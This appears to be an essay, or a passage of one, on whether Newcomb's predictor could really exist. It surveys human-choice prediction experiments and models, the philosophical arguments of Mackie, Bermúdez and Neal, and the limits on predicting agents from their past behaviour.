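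David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories built a machine out of relays to look for such patterns, and described it in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956). According to *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020), the machine kept track of whether it won the round before last, whether it then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it won the last round. These three facts define eight situations. For each situation, the machine had a counter, running from −3 to +3, that recorded whether repeating or changing would have won in the past. If the machine had won on both of its last two visits to the situation, it did what the counter recommended. If it had won on one of them, it followed the counter with odds of three to one. If it had lost both times, it chose at random.

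*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that a machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people, or 53.3%. Chance would give about 4,898 wins, and rarely over 100 more or fewer, so the machine certainly predicted people better than chance, although it was still wrong almost half the time.

Claude Shannon, a colleague of Hagelbarger's, built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. It used the same eight situations but recorded them from the opponent's side. If the opponent had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it guessed. When the two machines played several thousand rounds against each other, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues simulated both and got a similar result, with Shannon's machine ahead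 after 200 plays in each of ten games. But these scores are for predicting a machine, and a relay machine with eight situations is much more regular than a person. Breazu and colleagues also tried their own program against people. It usually won, but they left out the scores because the results varied widely from person to person and were too few to be statistically meaningful.

Tian and colleagues represent the opponent's reasoning more explicitly. Their program wins when the coins differ, so the human player wants to match it. The simplest player expects the program to repeat its last choice, and copies that choice. A player who thinks one step further expects the program to predict that she will repeat her last choice and to choose the opposite, so she switches. Each further step gives another rule, but with only two options the rules start to repeat after four. The program estimates how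 many steps the player is taking and how likely she is to change after a win or a loss. It revises these estimates after every round and allows for mistakes.

The program beat 27 of 30 volunteers, but that figure counts matches won, while 53.3% is the share of rounds it predicted correctly. Over 200 rounds, a program that was right only 55% of the time would finish ahead of about nine opponents in ten. A small advantage in each round makes a win nearly certain if the match is long enough, but Newcomb's problem has only one round.

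In other ways the guessing machines have a harder task than a Newcomb predictor. Their opponents try to be unpredictable and have no reason to prefer heads to tails, whereas someone choosing between one box and two has reasons and usually doesn't want to hide them. But a guessing machine has a record of the same person making the same choice many times before, which a Newcomb predictor lacks.

### Predicting from movements and brain activity

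One experiment predicted choices in Newcomb's problem itself. Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, recorded how participants moved a computer mouse while they heard the task explained and while they decided. The researchers used these movements to predict each decision before the participant made it, with 73% accuracy. They also found that the consistency of a person's movements before and during the decision was related to how long the person took, which they interpreted as a sign of indecision.

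If R were 0.73 for both choices, the predictor would easily be accurate enough for Newcomb's problem with the standard prizes. But 73% is the accuracy across both choices combined. In Shafir and Tversky's sample, where 65% took one box, a predictor could have scored 65% by always guessing one box. If the split was similar in the mouse-tracking study, the mouse movements added eight percentage points to what such a predictor would score, or 23 if the split was even.

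Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, proposes an "easily realizable experiment". As Neal describes it, the experiment uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. EEG can detect some decisions 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of having made them. A computer could use this signal to set the contents of the closed box before the participant knew what she had chosen.

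Slezak argued in 1998 that the standard Newcomb problem is incoherent in the same way as the sentence "This sentence is false", because a chooser who tries to anticipate the predictor is really trying to anticipate herself. That comparison works for a game in which the predictor puts the money in whichever box it expects her to leave. In the standard problem, however, the predictor can correctly predict that she will take both boxes, and she can then take them and get $1,000 without contradiction.

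Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between the prediction and the choice. In his version of the problem, the participant has ample time to think after the contents of the box are fixed, with pencil and paper if she wants them, and she may reach a conclusion she had never considered. The short interval also means that the EEG signal may come from the decision itself. The decision would then cause the prediction and, through it, the contents of the box, so a causal decision theorist could take one box too, and the two theories would no longer disagree.

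Brain scans can predict choices further ahead, but less accurately. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass, Heinze and Haynes, 2008) describes an experiment in which 14 people pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. To time their decisions, they watched a stream of letters and reported which one was on the screen when they decided. A computer program trained on patterns of brain activity predicted which button they would press, and was right about 60% of the time using activity from up to seven seconds before the reported decision. Chance was 50%, since people pressed the two buttons about equally often.

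Some or all of that advantage may have come from the order of the presses. Lages and Jaworska, in *How predictable are "spontaneous decisions" and "hidden intentions"?* (2012), trained a program only on people's previous presses and reached a comparable accuracy. Like Hagelbarger's relays, it exploited the fact that people are bad at being random. If brain activity carries traces of the previous press, a program that reads the scan could be exploiting this too.

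Electrodes inside the brain give more accurate predictions over shorter periods. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, in *Internally generated preactivation of single neurons in human medial frontal cortex predicts volition* (2011), recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes for medical reasons. With 256 neurons, they could predict a decision to move with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patient was aware of it. However, they were predicting that a movement was about to happen, while a Newcomb predictor has to predict which of two things a person will do.

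Much of the older evidence about brain signals also doesn't show how well they predict movement. Researchers typically line up their recordings at the moment of each movement and average the seconds before it. This can show that a signal nearly always precedes a movement, but it leaves out the times when the signal appeared and no movement followed. If those times are common, the signal is a poor guide to whether someone is about to move.

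### Models trained on human choices

The predictors described so far each handle one task. Binz and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), tried to build one that would handle many. They took Meta's large language model Llama and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and more than ten million choices. They then tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants they had left out of the training data.

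For every choice, Centaur gives a probability to each option. The main score is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person actually did, rather than the percentage of correct predictions, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about e^−0.44, or 64%. The specialised models gave it about 57%. Giving every option an equal probability would result in 50% on tasks with two options and less on tasks with more.

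Centaur's transcripts include what the same participant did earlier in the session, so some of its success may come from people repeating themselves. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that predicting people's answers does not explain how they think. This matters to psychology, but a predictor that only has to fill a box doesn't need an explanation. The larger problem for such a predictor is that the experiments consist mostly of long series of small decisions, and nothing in them resembles a single choice with a million dollars at stake.

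A predictor's modest score may also be due to inconsistency in people's choices rather than a fault in the model. Hey and Orme, in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994), asked 80 people to choose one gamble from each of 100 pairs, then to choose from the same pairs on another day. On average, people made the same choice about 75% of the time. A predictor that repeated each person's first-day answers would have been wrong about a quarter of their second-day choices.

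It is tempting to treat 75% as the limit for any predictor, but a predictor could do a little better. Suppose that on each occasion a person picks her preferred gamble with probability p, independently of what she picked before. She makes the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 0.75 when p is about 0.85. Someone who knew which gamble she preferred would be right 85% of the time. Someone who had seen only one of her choices would sometimes have seen her pick the other gamble, and would be right 75% of the time. If p varies from one pair of gambles to another, the best possible score falls somewhere between these two figures. To go beyond it, a predictor would need to know what makes her waver on a particular day.

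People who have thought about Newcomb's problem probably waver less over it than over two similar gambles. Anyone who has read Neal's paper could predict that Neal would take both boxes from a predictor that works with groups, and would very likely be right. A predictor's accuracy is limited by the people who enter the room undecided and make up their minds after the box is closed.

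## Does the argument need a predictor that could really exist?

Most of the predictors that people have built do only somewhat better than chance, and nobody has used one to award a real million-dollar prize. Some philosophers think that better technology would not help, because no situation could meet all the conditions of Newcomb's problem. If they are right, the predictor can only be a logical device. Others reply that a logical device is all an argument needs. Much of the disagreement is about what the chooser has to believe about the predictor, and whether she could have good reason to believe it.

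### The case that nobody could face the problem

Mackie (1977) makes the most sweeping objection, in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*. In his version, a "seer" has correctly predicted every player's choice so far. In a passage that Neal quotes, Mackie concludes that no conceivable situation satisfies all the conditions that readers naturally take the problem to specify.

The difficulty lies in explaining the seer's record. If the player's choice affects what is in the closed box, through a hidden trapdoor or influence backwards in time, then a causal theorist would take one box too, and there is no paradox. If the seer is merely a shrewd judge of people and the player could still choose either way, a perfect record looks like luck, and the player has little reason to expect it to continue. If the player's character already determines what she will do, the record makes sense,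 but Mackie calls the question of what she should do "idle". He softens this when her character influences the choice without rigidly determining it, but then the seer is no longer perfect.

Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, makes a weaker claim. In 2014 he called Newcomb's problem, even with a predictor that is right only 90% of the time, a "science-fictional situation" that no real person has faced or ever will. He still argues at length about what someone should do in it, so he evidently thinks an unrealistic decision problem can be worth solving.

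José Luis Bermúdez asked in 2018 whether the problem is useful at all, and argued that none of the real-life situations philosophers had offered as Newcomb problems qualifies. Nozick's example of the son with the scholarly gene shows how such cases can fail. If the son notices how strongly he is drawn to scholarship, choosing baseball gives him no further evidence about the gene, so even an evidential theorist would tell him to go to graduate school. Philosophers call this argument the "tickle defence", after the chooser's tickle of desire.

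Bermúdez ended with a challenge to anyone who thinks Newcomb's problem should make us rethink evidential decision theory. He asked them to describe a decision problem in full, show that it meets the required conditions, and explain convincingly how a rational chooser could have the conditional probabilities it calls for. He did not think it would help to invent ever more elaborate explanations of a mysterious being's powers.

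### What a stipulation has to deliver

The obvious reply is that thought experiments don't have to be realistic. One reader argued in a comment on the blog post *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016) that whoever invents a thought experiment can set up its world as they like, so critics may object that the set-up is inconsistent or irrelevant, but not that it is unrealistic. Decision theories are also meant to be general, so it counts against a theory if it gives bad advice in a situation that could arise, even if that situation never does.

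On this view, Ahmed's remark does not undermine the problem. Mackie's claim would, if true, because an inconsistent description cannot show what anyone should do. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) defended the problem's legitimacy against several critics, including Slezak. He also compared it with the toxin puzzle, in which a person is offered a large reward for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not she later drinks it. Burgess thinks both problems show that people can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it, which we can learn without building a predictor.

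Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, assume that the predictor succeeds and do not discuss how a player could rationally come to believe this. But they require that its success not be accidental. If it came from a run of lucky guesses, they write, it would be no guide to the next prediction, and the player should take both boxes.

Nozick made a stipulation about the chooser as well. As Schmidtz and Wright note, his original version gives her "enormous confidence" in the predictor. This is the part that matters for the choice, because she has to act on her own credences, whatever the predictor's true accuracy may be. Neal's requirement that nothing she knows about herself should shift her estimate of the predictor's accuracy can be put as an equation. Let C be the event that the prediction is correct, A₁ that she takes one box, A₂ that she takes both, and B everything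 else she knows. Then her credences must satisfy

Pr(C | A₁ & B) = Pr(C | A₂ & B) = R

B may include many things the agent knows, for example that she lives in Paris, has a headache, hated her decision theory course and has just remembered Nozick's argument for two boxes.

The condition is easier to believe when R is very high. If the predictor is right about 90% of people, a chooser might suspect that she is among the unusual 10% it cannot predict. That is harder to believe when the predictor is right about 99.99% of people and the exceptions are only 0.01%.

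The two theories can still conflict if the condition holds only roughly. Let a be her credence that the million is there if she takes one box, and b her credence that it is there if she takes both. The evidential payoffs are

one box: a × $1,000,000

both boxes: b × $1,000,000 + $1,000

so EDT recommends one box whenever a − b is greater than 0.001. Under Neal's condition, a = R and b = 1 − R, which gives the usual threshold of 0.5005. But any other pair of credences with a large enough gap would also set EDT against CDT. The conflict disappears only if her choice tells her almost nothing about what is in the box.

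### The philosophy student on the quiz show

Viger and colleagues begin their paper with a story about two contestants on a quiz show. An oracle called Cassandra, whose predictions are right 99% of the time, has interviewed both contestants and predicted their choices. The first contestant, a single working parent of three, takes only the closed box. The second contestant's classmates scoff at her for leaving $1,000 behind, but the closed box contains $1,000,000.

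The second contestant is a graduate student in philosophy. She tells the host that Cassandra asked her about nothing else. She reasons that her choice cannot change what is in the box, takes both and goes home with $1,000.

The story is meant to make two-boxers look foolish, but Neal points out that the student can work out what is in the box before she chooses. Her classmates' reaction shows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. Cassandra knew only that she was a philosophy student, so Cassandra must have predicted two boxes. The student's credence that the box holds the million should therefore be close to zero whichever option she chooses, and evidential and causal theorists would both tell her to take two boxes.

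Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has only just started graduate school, has never heard what philosophers think about Newcomb's problem, and has classmates who keep quiet. Her own choice is then some evidence of how philosophy students choose, and therefore of what Cassandra predicted. But Neal adds that she used to be a military intelligence officer. If she thinks this makes her unlike other philosophy students, she may doubt that Cassandra's record has much bearing on her case, and the condition fails again.

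The story also fits badly with the argument it introduces. Viger and colleagues argue that a player's psychological make-up influences both Cassandra's prediction and the player's later choice. They compare the choice to the follow-through in a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has gone, but a golfer who plans to leave it out will hit the ball badly. Similarly, they argue, only someone disposed to carry out a one-box choice can reliably get the million into the box. This requires a predictor that responds to the player's disposition, but the Cassandra of the story asked the student only what she was studying. A firm resolve to take one box would not have changed the student's answer.

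### What private knowledge does to the chooser's credence

Neal calculated how much difference a participant's private knowledge makes when the predictor bases its predictions on groups. In one set of calculations, the predictor uses two groups of equal size and is 70% accurate. The participant knows which of these groups she is in. She also knows which of two further groups she belongs to, such as people who did or did not develop a headache while thinking, but the predictor ignores these.

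She reasons in four steps:

1. She has no idea how common one-boxing is in any of the four combinations of groups, so she treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
2. She knows that the predictor's accuracy is 0.70, so she discards any set of rates that would make this impossible.
3. She treats her own choice as evidence about the rate among people who share both her groups.
4. From the revised rates, she calculates how likely the predictor is to have predicted her choice.

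The table shows the credence she reaches. It is the same whether she takes one box or both, apart from small errors in the simulation.

| Sizes of the two private groups | Credence if she is in the larger | Credence if she is in the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.725 | 0.662 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.735 | 0.562 |

If 80% of people are like her, they largely determine how the predictor treats her whole group, so she can infer a lot about the prediction from her choice. If only 20% are like her, the prediction depends mostly on people about whom she can infer little from her choice. The changes balance out across the population, since 0.8 × 0.735 + 0.2 × 0.562 is 0.70.

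A credence of 0.562 violates Neal's condition, but the theories still conflict. One-boxing has an evidential payoff of $562,000, against $439,000 for two-boxing. EDT recommends one box even in the most lopsided case in Neal's tables, where the participant knows that she is in a group with only 20% of the population and initially expects two-boxing to be more common than one-boxing. Her credence that the prediction is right is 0.769 if she takes one box but only 0.287 if she takes both, so a is 0.769 and b is 0.713. The evidential payoffs are then $769,000 for one-boxing and $714,000 for two-boxing.

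Some kinds of ignorance keep a participant's credence that the prediction is right at exactly R, the predictor's accuracy. In Neal's earlier example, the predictor predicts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for about 13.9% of people in the larger. If a participant knows this rule and her own group, her choice gives her no evidence about the prediction. In the smaller group she can be sure of the million, and in the larger group her credence in it is 0.139 whatever she does. If she knows the rule but not her group, her choice does give her evidence. Out of every 1,000 people, 150 take one box, and the predictor predicts this correctly for roughly 115.5 of them. If she takes one box, her credence that the prediction is right is 115.5/150, or 0.770, which equals R. The calculation for two boxes gives the same answer.

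Groups based on age or height would not work, because people know their own age and height. They are much less likely to know their brain volume or which variant of a gene they carry. A participant may even know her group, as long as she has no information that distinguishes it from the others. If she knows that there are two equal groups, and has the same beliefs about how people choose in each, her credence stays at 0.70. If she knows that the groups contain 80% and 20% of the population, her credence becomes about 0.717 if she is in the larger group and 0.631 if she is in the smaller. If she doesn't know which group is larger, it stays at 0.70.

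People plausibly know little about how others choose. Nozick observed that each side in the debate tends to think the other is being silly. Robert Stalnaker recalled that he first saw no puzzle in the predictor's 90% record, because he wrongly took it as obvious that nearly everyone would take both boxes. The organisers could also keep the groups secret, or make them so narrow that a trait which seems unusual to the participant is common within her group. Neal admits that they could not guarantee success. Someone who thinks of a seemingly brilliant new argument for taking both boxes may conclude that no predictor could have anticipated it.

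### One prediction for everybody

Neal also describes an impersonal version of the problem, in which the predictor knows nothing about the individual but has a good estimate of q, the share of the population that would take one box. It puts the million in every closed box if q is above 0.5 and leaves them all empty if q is below 0.5. Participants learn that q is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

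Suppose that R is 0.8. A participant who knows nothing else gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. If she also sees herself as typical, she expects to take one box with a probability of 0.8 if q is 0.8, and with a probability of 0.2 if q is 0.2. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, then gives her credence in the million if she takes one box:

Pr(q = R | A₁) = 0.5 × R / [0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)] = R

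Her credence that the box is empty if she takes both is likewise

Pr(q = 1 − R | A₂) = 0.5 × R / [0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)] = R

So her credence meets the condition even though the predictor has no more skill than the friend who writes "fish" every Friday. The difference is that she doesn't know which prediction this predictor always makes, and her own choice is evidence about that prediction.

The organisers would still have to find an R that is accurate for the people who hear it. Let m(R) be the share of people who make the more popular choice after hearing R. The organisers need m(R) = R. If m is continuous, and people told 0.5 do not split exactly evenly, some R above 0.5 will work, by the same reasoning that guarantees an accurate public forecast.

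Participants must also know little about the population and see themselves as typical of it, so a class of students who all know each other would be a bad choice. Neal instead suggests Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the last week.

Neal hopes that this version will persuade one-boxers to take both boxes. They often point out that they end up richer, but here either everybody finds the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population. He then argues that the standard problem with group predictions is similar. Common causes, such as upbringing or education, link a person's choice to the prediction. If she knew exactly what they were, it would be clear that she should take both boxes, and since this holds for every possible set of causes, she should also take both when she doesn't know them. Ahmed rejects this last step,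 because her act is evidence about what is in the box only until she learns the causes. He thinks that choosing before she learns them and choosing afterwards are different problems, and that she can rationally take one box in the first and both in the second. Assuming that the change in evidence doesn't matter would mean assuming that EDT is wrong.

### Is the problem underspecified?

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, accept the stipulated predictor but argue that the usual description leaves open which game the player is playing. Newcomb told Benford, who had worked with him, that he would just take the closed box because there was no point in fighting a "God-like being". The paper describes two players, Fearful, who takes one box, and Realist, who takes both.

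Let y be the choice and g the prediction. There are two ways to write the joint probability of y and g:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Each way corresponds to a simple Bayes net, a diagram of how the probabilities of some variables depend on others. In the first, which Fearful uses, the predictor controls P(g | y), its accuracy given each choice, and the player controls P(y). If the predictor is perfect, the player does best to take one box. In the second, which Realist uses, the predictor controls P(g), the chance that the million is there, and the player controls P(y | g). She can make P(y | g) the same for both predictions, since she doesn't know which one the predictor made, and she then does best to take both boxes.

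Wolpert and Benford prove that the player and the predictor cannot both have all this control. Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time given either choice, and that the player takes one box with a probability of 0.5. She then takes one box in 90% of the cases where the predictor expected her to take one, and in 10% of the cases where it expected her to take both. Her choice depends statistically on the prediction, which Realist's game does not allow. If the predictor is better than chance, her choice and the prediction can be independent only if she is certain to take one box or certain to take both. This conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy, so Wolpert and Benford call the perfect predictor a red herring. They conclude that the problem only seems to set two principles of rational choice against each other, because Fearful and Realist both maximise expected payoff but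 are playing different games.

Neal replies that Realist's game is not Newcomb's problem. If the prediction is statistically independent of the choice, the predictor has no skill, but every version of the problem gives it skill. A causal theorist can agree that the prediction will probably match her choice and still think that her choice has no effect on the prediction. Similarly, Nadia's order usually matches her friend's hidden slip, although neither affects the other once he has written the slip.

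This reply seems right. Wolpert and Benford leave causation out of their analysis because they consider it controversial, and they say that nothing changes if the "prediction" comes after the choice. For a causal theorist the order matters, since a choice made first could cause the million to be there. Their proof shows that a chooser cannot treat the prediction as both skilful and statistically unrelated to what she does. It doesn't settle whether she should act on a statistical link that is not causal, which is what Fearful and a real two-boxer disagree about.

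### Does Neal meet Bermúdez's challenge?

Neal presents his scenarios as an answer to Bermúdez, and they largely succeed. They describe how the predictor gets its data, how it makes each prediction, what the participants know and where the chooser's conditional probabilities come from. She doesn't know how people like her tend to choose, so her own choice is evidence about them, and the predictor relies on the same tendencies. The scenarios involve nothing supernatural. The conflict between the two theories is also fairly robust, because it arises as long as her choice shifts her credence that the million is there by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

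Neal's argument is weakest on the chooser's state of mind. His calculations start from simple assumptions, such as treating every rate of one-boxing as equally likely, and allow for one or two facts about the participant. Real people know far more about themselves and cannot do the calculation. Neal accepts that whether anyone could produce a valid Newcomb problem this way is an empirical question that nobody is likely to settle. He also needs some participants to reason badly, because perfectly rational ones would all make the same choice. Bermúdez could fairly say that Neal has shown how a rational chooser might have the right credences, but not that any actual chooser would.

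Bermúdez asked for a full description and a convincing explanation, not an actual experiment. Neal supplies both for a predictor of modest accuracy. This answers the charge that the conditions of the problem cannot all be true at once, and gives one-boxers and two-boxers something definite to disagree about even if nobody ever builds the facility.

Predictions from groups are unlikely to be as accurate as Mackie's seer, who has never been wrong, or Nozick's predictor, which has to be almost certain to be right. Neal does not claim that they could be. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may be beyond any possible technology.

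## What does a model of the decision add to a forecast?

A predictor that works from group statistics represents nothing about how a person decides, while a simulation of the person's thoughts reproduces the whole decision. People use a method between these two on each other every day. They work out what someone believes and wants, and then what it would make sense for that person to do.

A model of the decision helps when circumstances change. Suppose the restaurant takes the fish off the menu. Nadia's friend knows she has ordered it nine times in ten, but he can't infer from that what she will order instead. If he also knows that she dislikes cream and likes lemon, he can read the new menu and make a prediction. He could also show the menu to a running copy of Nadia and see what it ordered, without knowing why.

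### Ascribing beliefs and aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the middle method the intentional stance. The predictor treats the agent as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. Someone could predict its next move from the physical state of its circuits, or from knowledge of how its program works. But an opponent usually looks for the best move on the board and expects the computer to make it, which takes far less work and requires no access to the machine.

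The agent does not need to have beliefs in any deep sense. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give the example of a bear, which hibernates as if it believed low temperatures make food scarce. Describing the bear this way helps people anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes.

Dennett also thought that a predictor without the intentional stance would miss something, however good its physics. In his example, a man phones his wife to say he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian who predicts everything from the motion of particles could reach the same prediction, but only after an enormous calculation, and it would be astonished that the eavesdropper managed without one.

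In 1995 the computer scientists Brafman and Tennenholtz turned this kind of reasoning into a formal procedure in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*. Their model of an agent has three parts: the states of the world it considers plausible (its beliefs), a utility function that scores outcomes, and a criterion for choosing under uncertainty. Under what they call the agency hypothesis, the agent always follows a plan that is best by its own criterion, given its beliefs and utilities. An observer who knows the agent's goal and criterion can then infer its beliefs from its past acts and use them to predict its next act.

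Their example is a robot looking for a can that is in one of three positions, A, B or C. The robot can recognise the can from two metres away and prefers short routes. One plan is to go to A and then, if the can isn't there, to B. Finding the can at A after 11 metres is worth 19, and finding it at B after 15 metres is worth 15. A robot that treats only A and B as plausible would score this plan at 15 if it judges plans by their worst result, or at 17 if it averages the results.

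The observer predicts the robot's behaviour in three steps:

1. He sees the robot set off on a path that would be best only if A and B were plausible and C was not. If it had only one position in mind, it would head straight there. If it had all three in mind, it would keep closer to the middle. He therefore ascribes to it the belief that the can is at A or B.
2. When the robot gets close enough to see both positions, he updates the ascribed belief. If the can is at B, only B remains.
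3. He works out the best act for a robot with that belief, and predicts that it will turn towards B.

In the second step, the observer keeps every possibility that the new information hasn't ruled out. If the information has ruled out all of them, he may ascribe any belief that fits it, and the model loses much of its predictive power. If there were a fourth position, D, and the robot found nothing at A or B, the observer could not say whether it would try C or D next.

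Newcomb's problem raises a different difficulty for this method. Neal points out that the problem's description fixes what the chooser wants and what she believes about the set-up. People who choose differently must therefore use different decision rules, or apply the same rule more or less well. A friend who knows that Nadia wants money and that she trusts the predictor still can't tell how many boxes she will take. Predicting that she will do what is rational doesn't help, because people disagree about what that is. He needs to know whether she reasons like a causal or an evidential theorist, but Brafman and Tennenholtz's procedure takes the agent's decision criterion as given.

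### Agents that make mistakes

Under the agency hypothesis, an agent can have false beliefs but must choose well given its beliefs and goals. For example, a robot that heads for A when the can is at C is behaving sensibly if it thinks the can is at A.

Suppose Nadia, who dislikes cream, orders a pasta dish that comes in it. If her friend assumes she ordered to suit her usual tastes, he has to conclude that she didn't know about the cream. If she misread the menu, he is right, and he can predict that she will be surprised when the plate arrives. But if she was tired and said the wrong name, he has attributed to her a belief she doesn't have. If he instead explains the slip as a change in her tastes, he may wrongly expect her to order the same dish from a clearer menu.

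Sometimes no beliefs fit the agent's behaviour. If the robot rolled away from all three positions, no belief about the can would make its path the best one, and Brafman and Tennenholtz's procedure would stop without an answer. In such cases Dennett recommended looking at how the agent works. Someone who knows that a chess program has a bug can predict a blunder that someone using only the intentional stance would miss.

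A model can also include the agent's mistakes. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) splits an agent's behaviour into two stages. The agent first forms beliefs from what it observes, then chooses acts based on those beliefs. It can fall short of the ideal at either stage, for example by interpreting evidence too optimistically or by sometimes choosing a worse act than its beliefs support. The modeller sets a standard of ideal behaviour and estimates from the data how the agent departs from it. Jarrett and colleagues note that most earlier methods for inferring an agent's aims from its behaviour assumed that the agent was ideal or nearly so.

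Allowing for mistakes also lets more explanations fit the same behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann point out that an agent that perfectly pursues a goal acts exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always makes the worst possible choice for achieving it. Behaviour alone cannot show which description is right, and they argue that preferring the simpler one doesn't solve the problem. A predictor that only has to fill a box can ignore this ambiguity unless something changes how well the agent reasons, such as a good night's sleep or a course in decision theory.

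### How far behaviour determines what an agent will do next

The main attraction of a model is that it can make predictions about situations in which nobody has observed the agent. Bellot and colleagues asked how many of these predictions the agent's past behaviour can guarantee. They wrote about AI systems, but their mathematics applies to any agent that meets their assumptions:

- The agent's behaviour follows from a causal world model, which represents how some things affect others.
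- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.
- It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model.
- The observer has data on what follows from each decision, including the resulting utility, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Under these assumptions, the agent is fully predictable in the familiar environment, because the observer can calculate the best decision there and the agent's beliefs lead it to the same one. In a new environment, the agent's decision may depend on parts of its world model that have never affected its behaviour.

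Their worked example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is either at a target level or at one other level, and on hidden factors that divide patients into five equally common types. Only types 1 and 4 have blood pressure at the target level. The hospital then starts treating people who also take a second drug, which brings everybody's blood pressure to the target level. Which treatment will the AI now prefer?

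Bellot and colleagues construct two world models, called A and B here, that fit all the earlier data equally well. The table lists the patients who would do well on each treatment once everyone takes the second drug.

| Patient type | At target level without second drug | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
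| 2 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share who do well | | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A would choose treatment 1, and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0. The models match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at the target level, but differ for the other three types, whom nobody has observed at that level.

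The same reasoning gives the main bound. For the 40% of patients who were already at the target level, the second drug changes nothing, so the earlier results still hold. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, and treatment 0 worked for half of them, or 20% of all patients. Nobody knows what the AI expects for the other 60%. In the worst case for treatment 1, it expects treatment 1 to fail for all of them and treatment 0 to work for all of them. The advantage of treatment 1 in the AI's model is therefore at least

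0.40 − (0.20 + 0.60) = −0.40

and the advantage of treatment 0 is at least

0.20 − (0.40 + 0.60) = −0.80

The observer could rule out one treatment if the other's minimum advantage were above zero. Neither is, so he can't rule out either.

More generally, let w be the share of observed cases in which the new condition already held, and let m and m′ be the average utilities of two decisions in those cases. In the simplest version, where the decision does not affect the condition and the observer knows nothing else about the case, he can be sure that the agent will not make the second decision in preference to the first if

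w × m − [w × m′ + (1 − w)] > 0

which is the same as m − m′ > (1 − w)/w. Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails for both orderings of the two decisions, there is always a pair of world models, like A and B, that fit the data and favour different decisions.

Since utilities run from 0 to 1, m − m′ is at most 1, so the observer can rule something out only if the "new" condition already held in more than half of the cases he observed. In the medical example, m − m′ is 0.5, so more than two-thirds of the earlier patients would need to have been at the target level.

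Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. If the AI's beliefs about the familiar environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the two bounds fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI ignores small differences in utility, the minimum advantage has to exceed the smallest difference it responds to. If the AI knows that something has changed but not how, no amount of earlier data can rule out any decision. Observing the AI in several environments helps, because fewer world models then fit its behaviour.

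These limits apply to certainty, and a predictor that can tolerate some errors may do better by judging some world models more plausible than others, as people do when they guess what a friend will do in a new city. But the result undermines the idea that ascribing beliefs and aims to an agent is enough to predict it safely in new situations. Observers can ascribe only the beliefs that the agent's behaviour has revealed, and what it does in a new situation may depend on its other beliefs. A copy of the agent avoids this problem because it has the agent's whole world model, including the parts that have never affected the agent's behaviour.

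### Running a copy

David Lewis, a causal decision theorist, thought that simulation was the best way to predict a choice. In a 1979 passage that Neal quotes, Lewis calls it "the potentially predictive process par excellence". To predict whether he will take his thousand dollars, he writes, someone should make a replica of him, such as an atom-for-atom duplicate, put it in a replica of his situation and see what it does.

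In his paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Lewis argued that each prisoner can serve as a replica of the other. If two prisoners think alike, what one does is evidence of what the other will do, even though they are not exact copies. Copies can therefore vary in accuracy, and a predictor might use a rough one.

Neal describes what a good model of the decision would require. While the participant is in the examination room, the predictor measures her brain and body in great detail. It then simulates her deliberation faster than real time and fills the closed box according to the result before she starts to deliberate. The simulation has to include the room where she will deliberate, and that room has to be sealed off, because anything that reached her from outside could change her mind.

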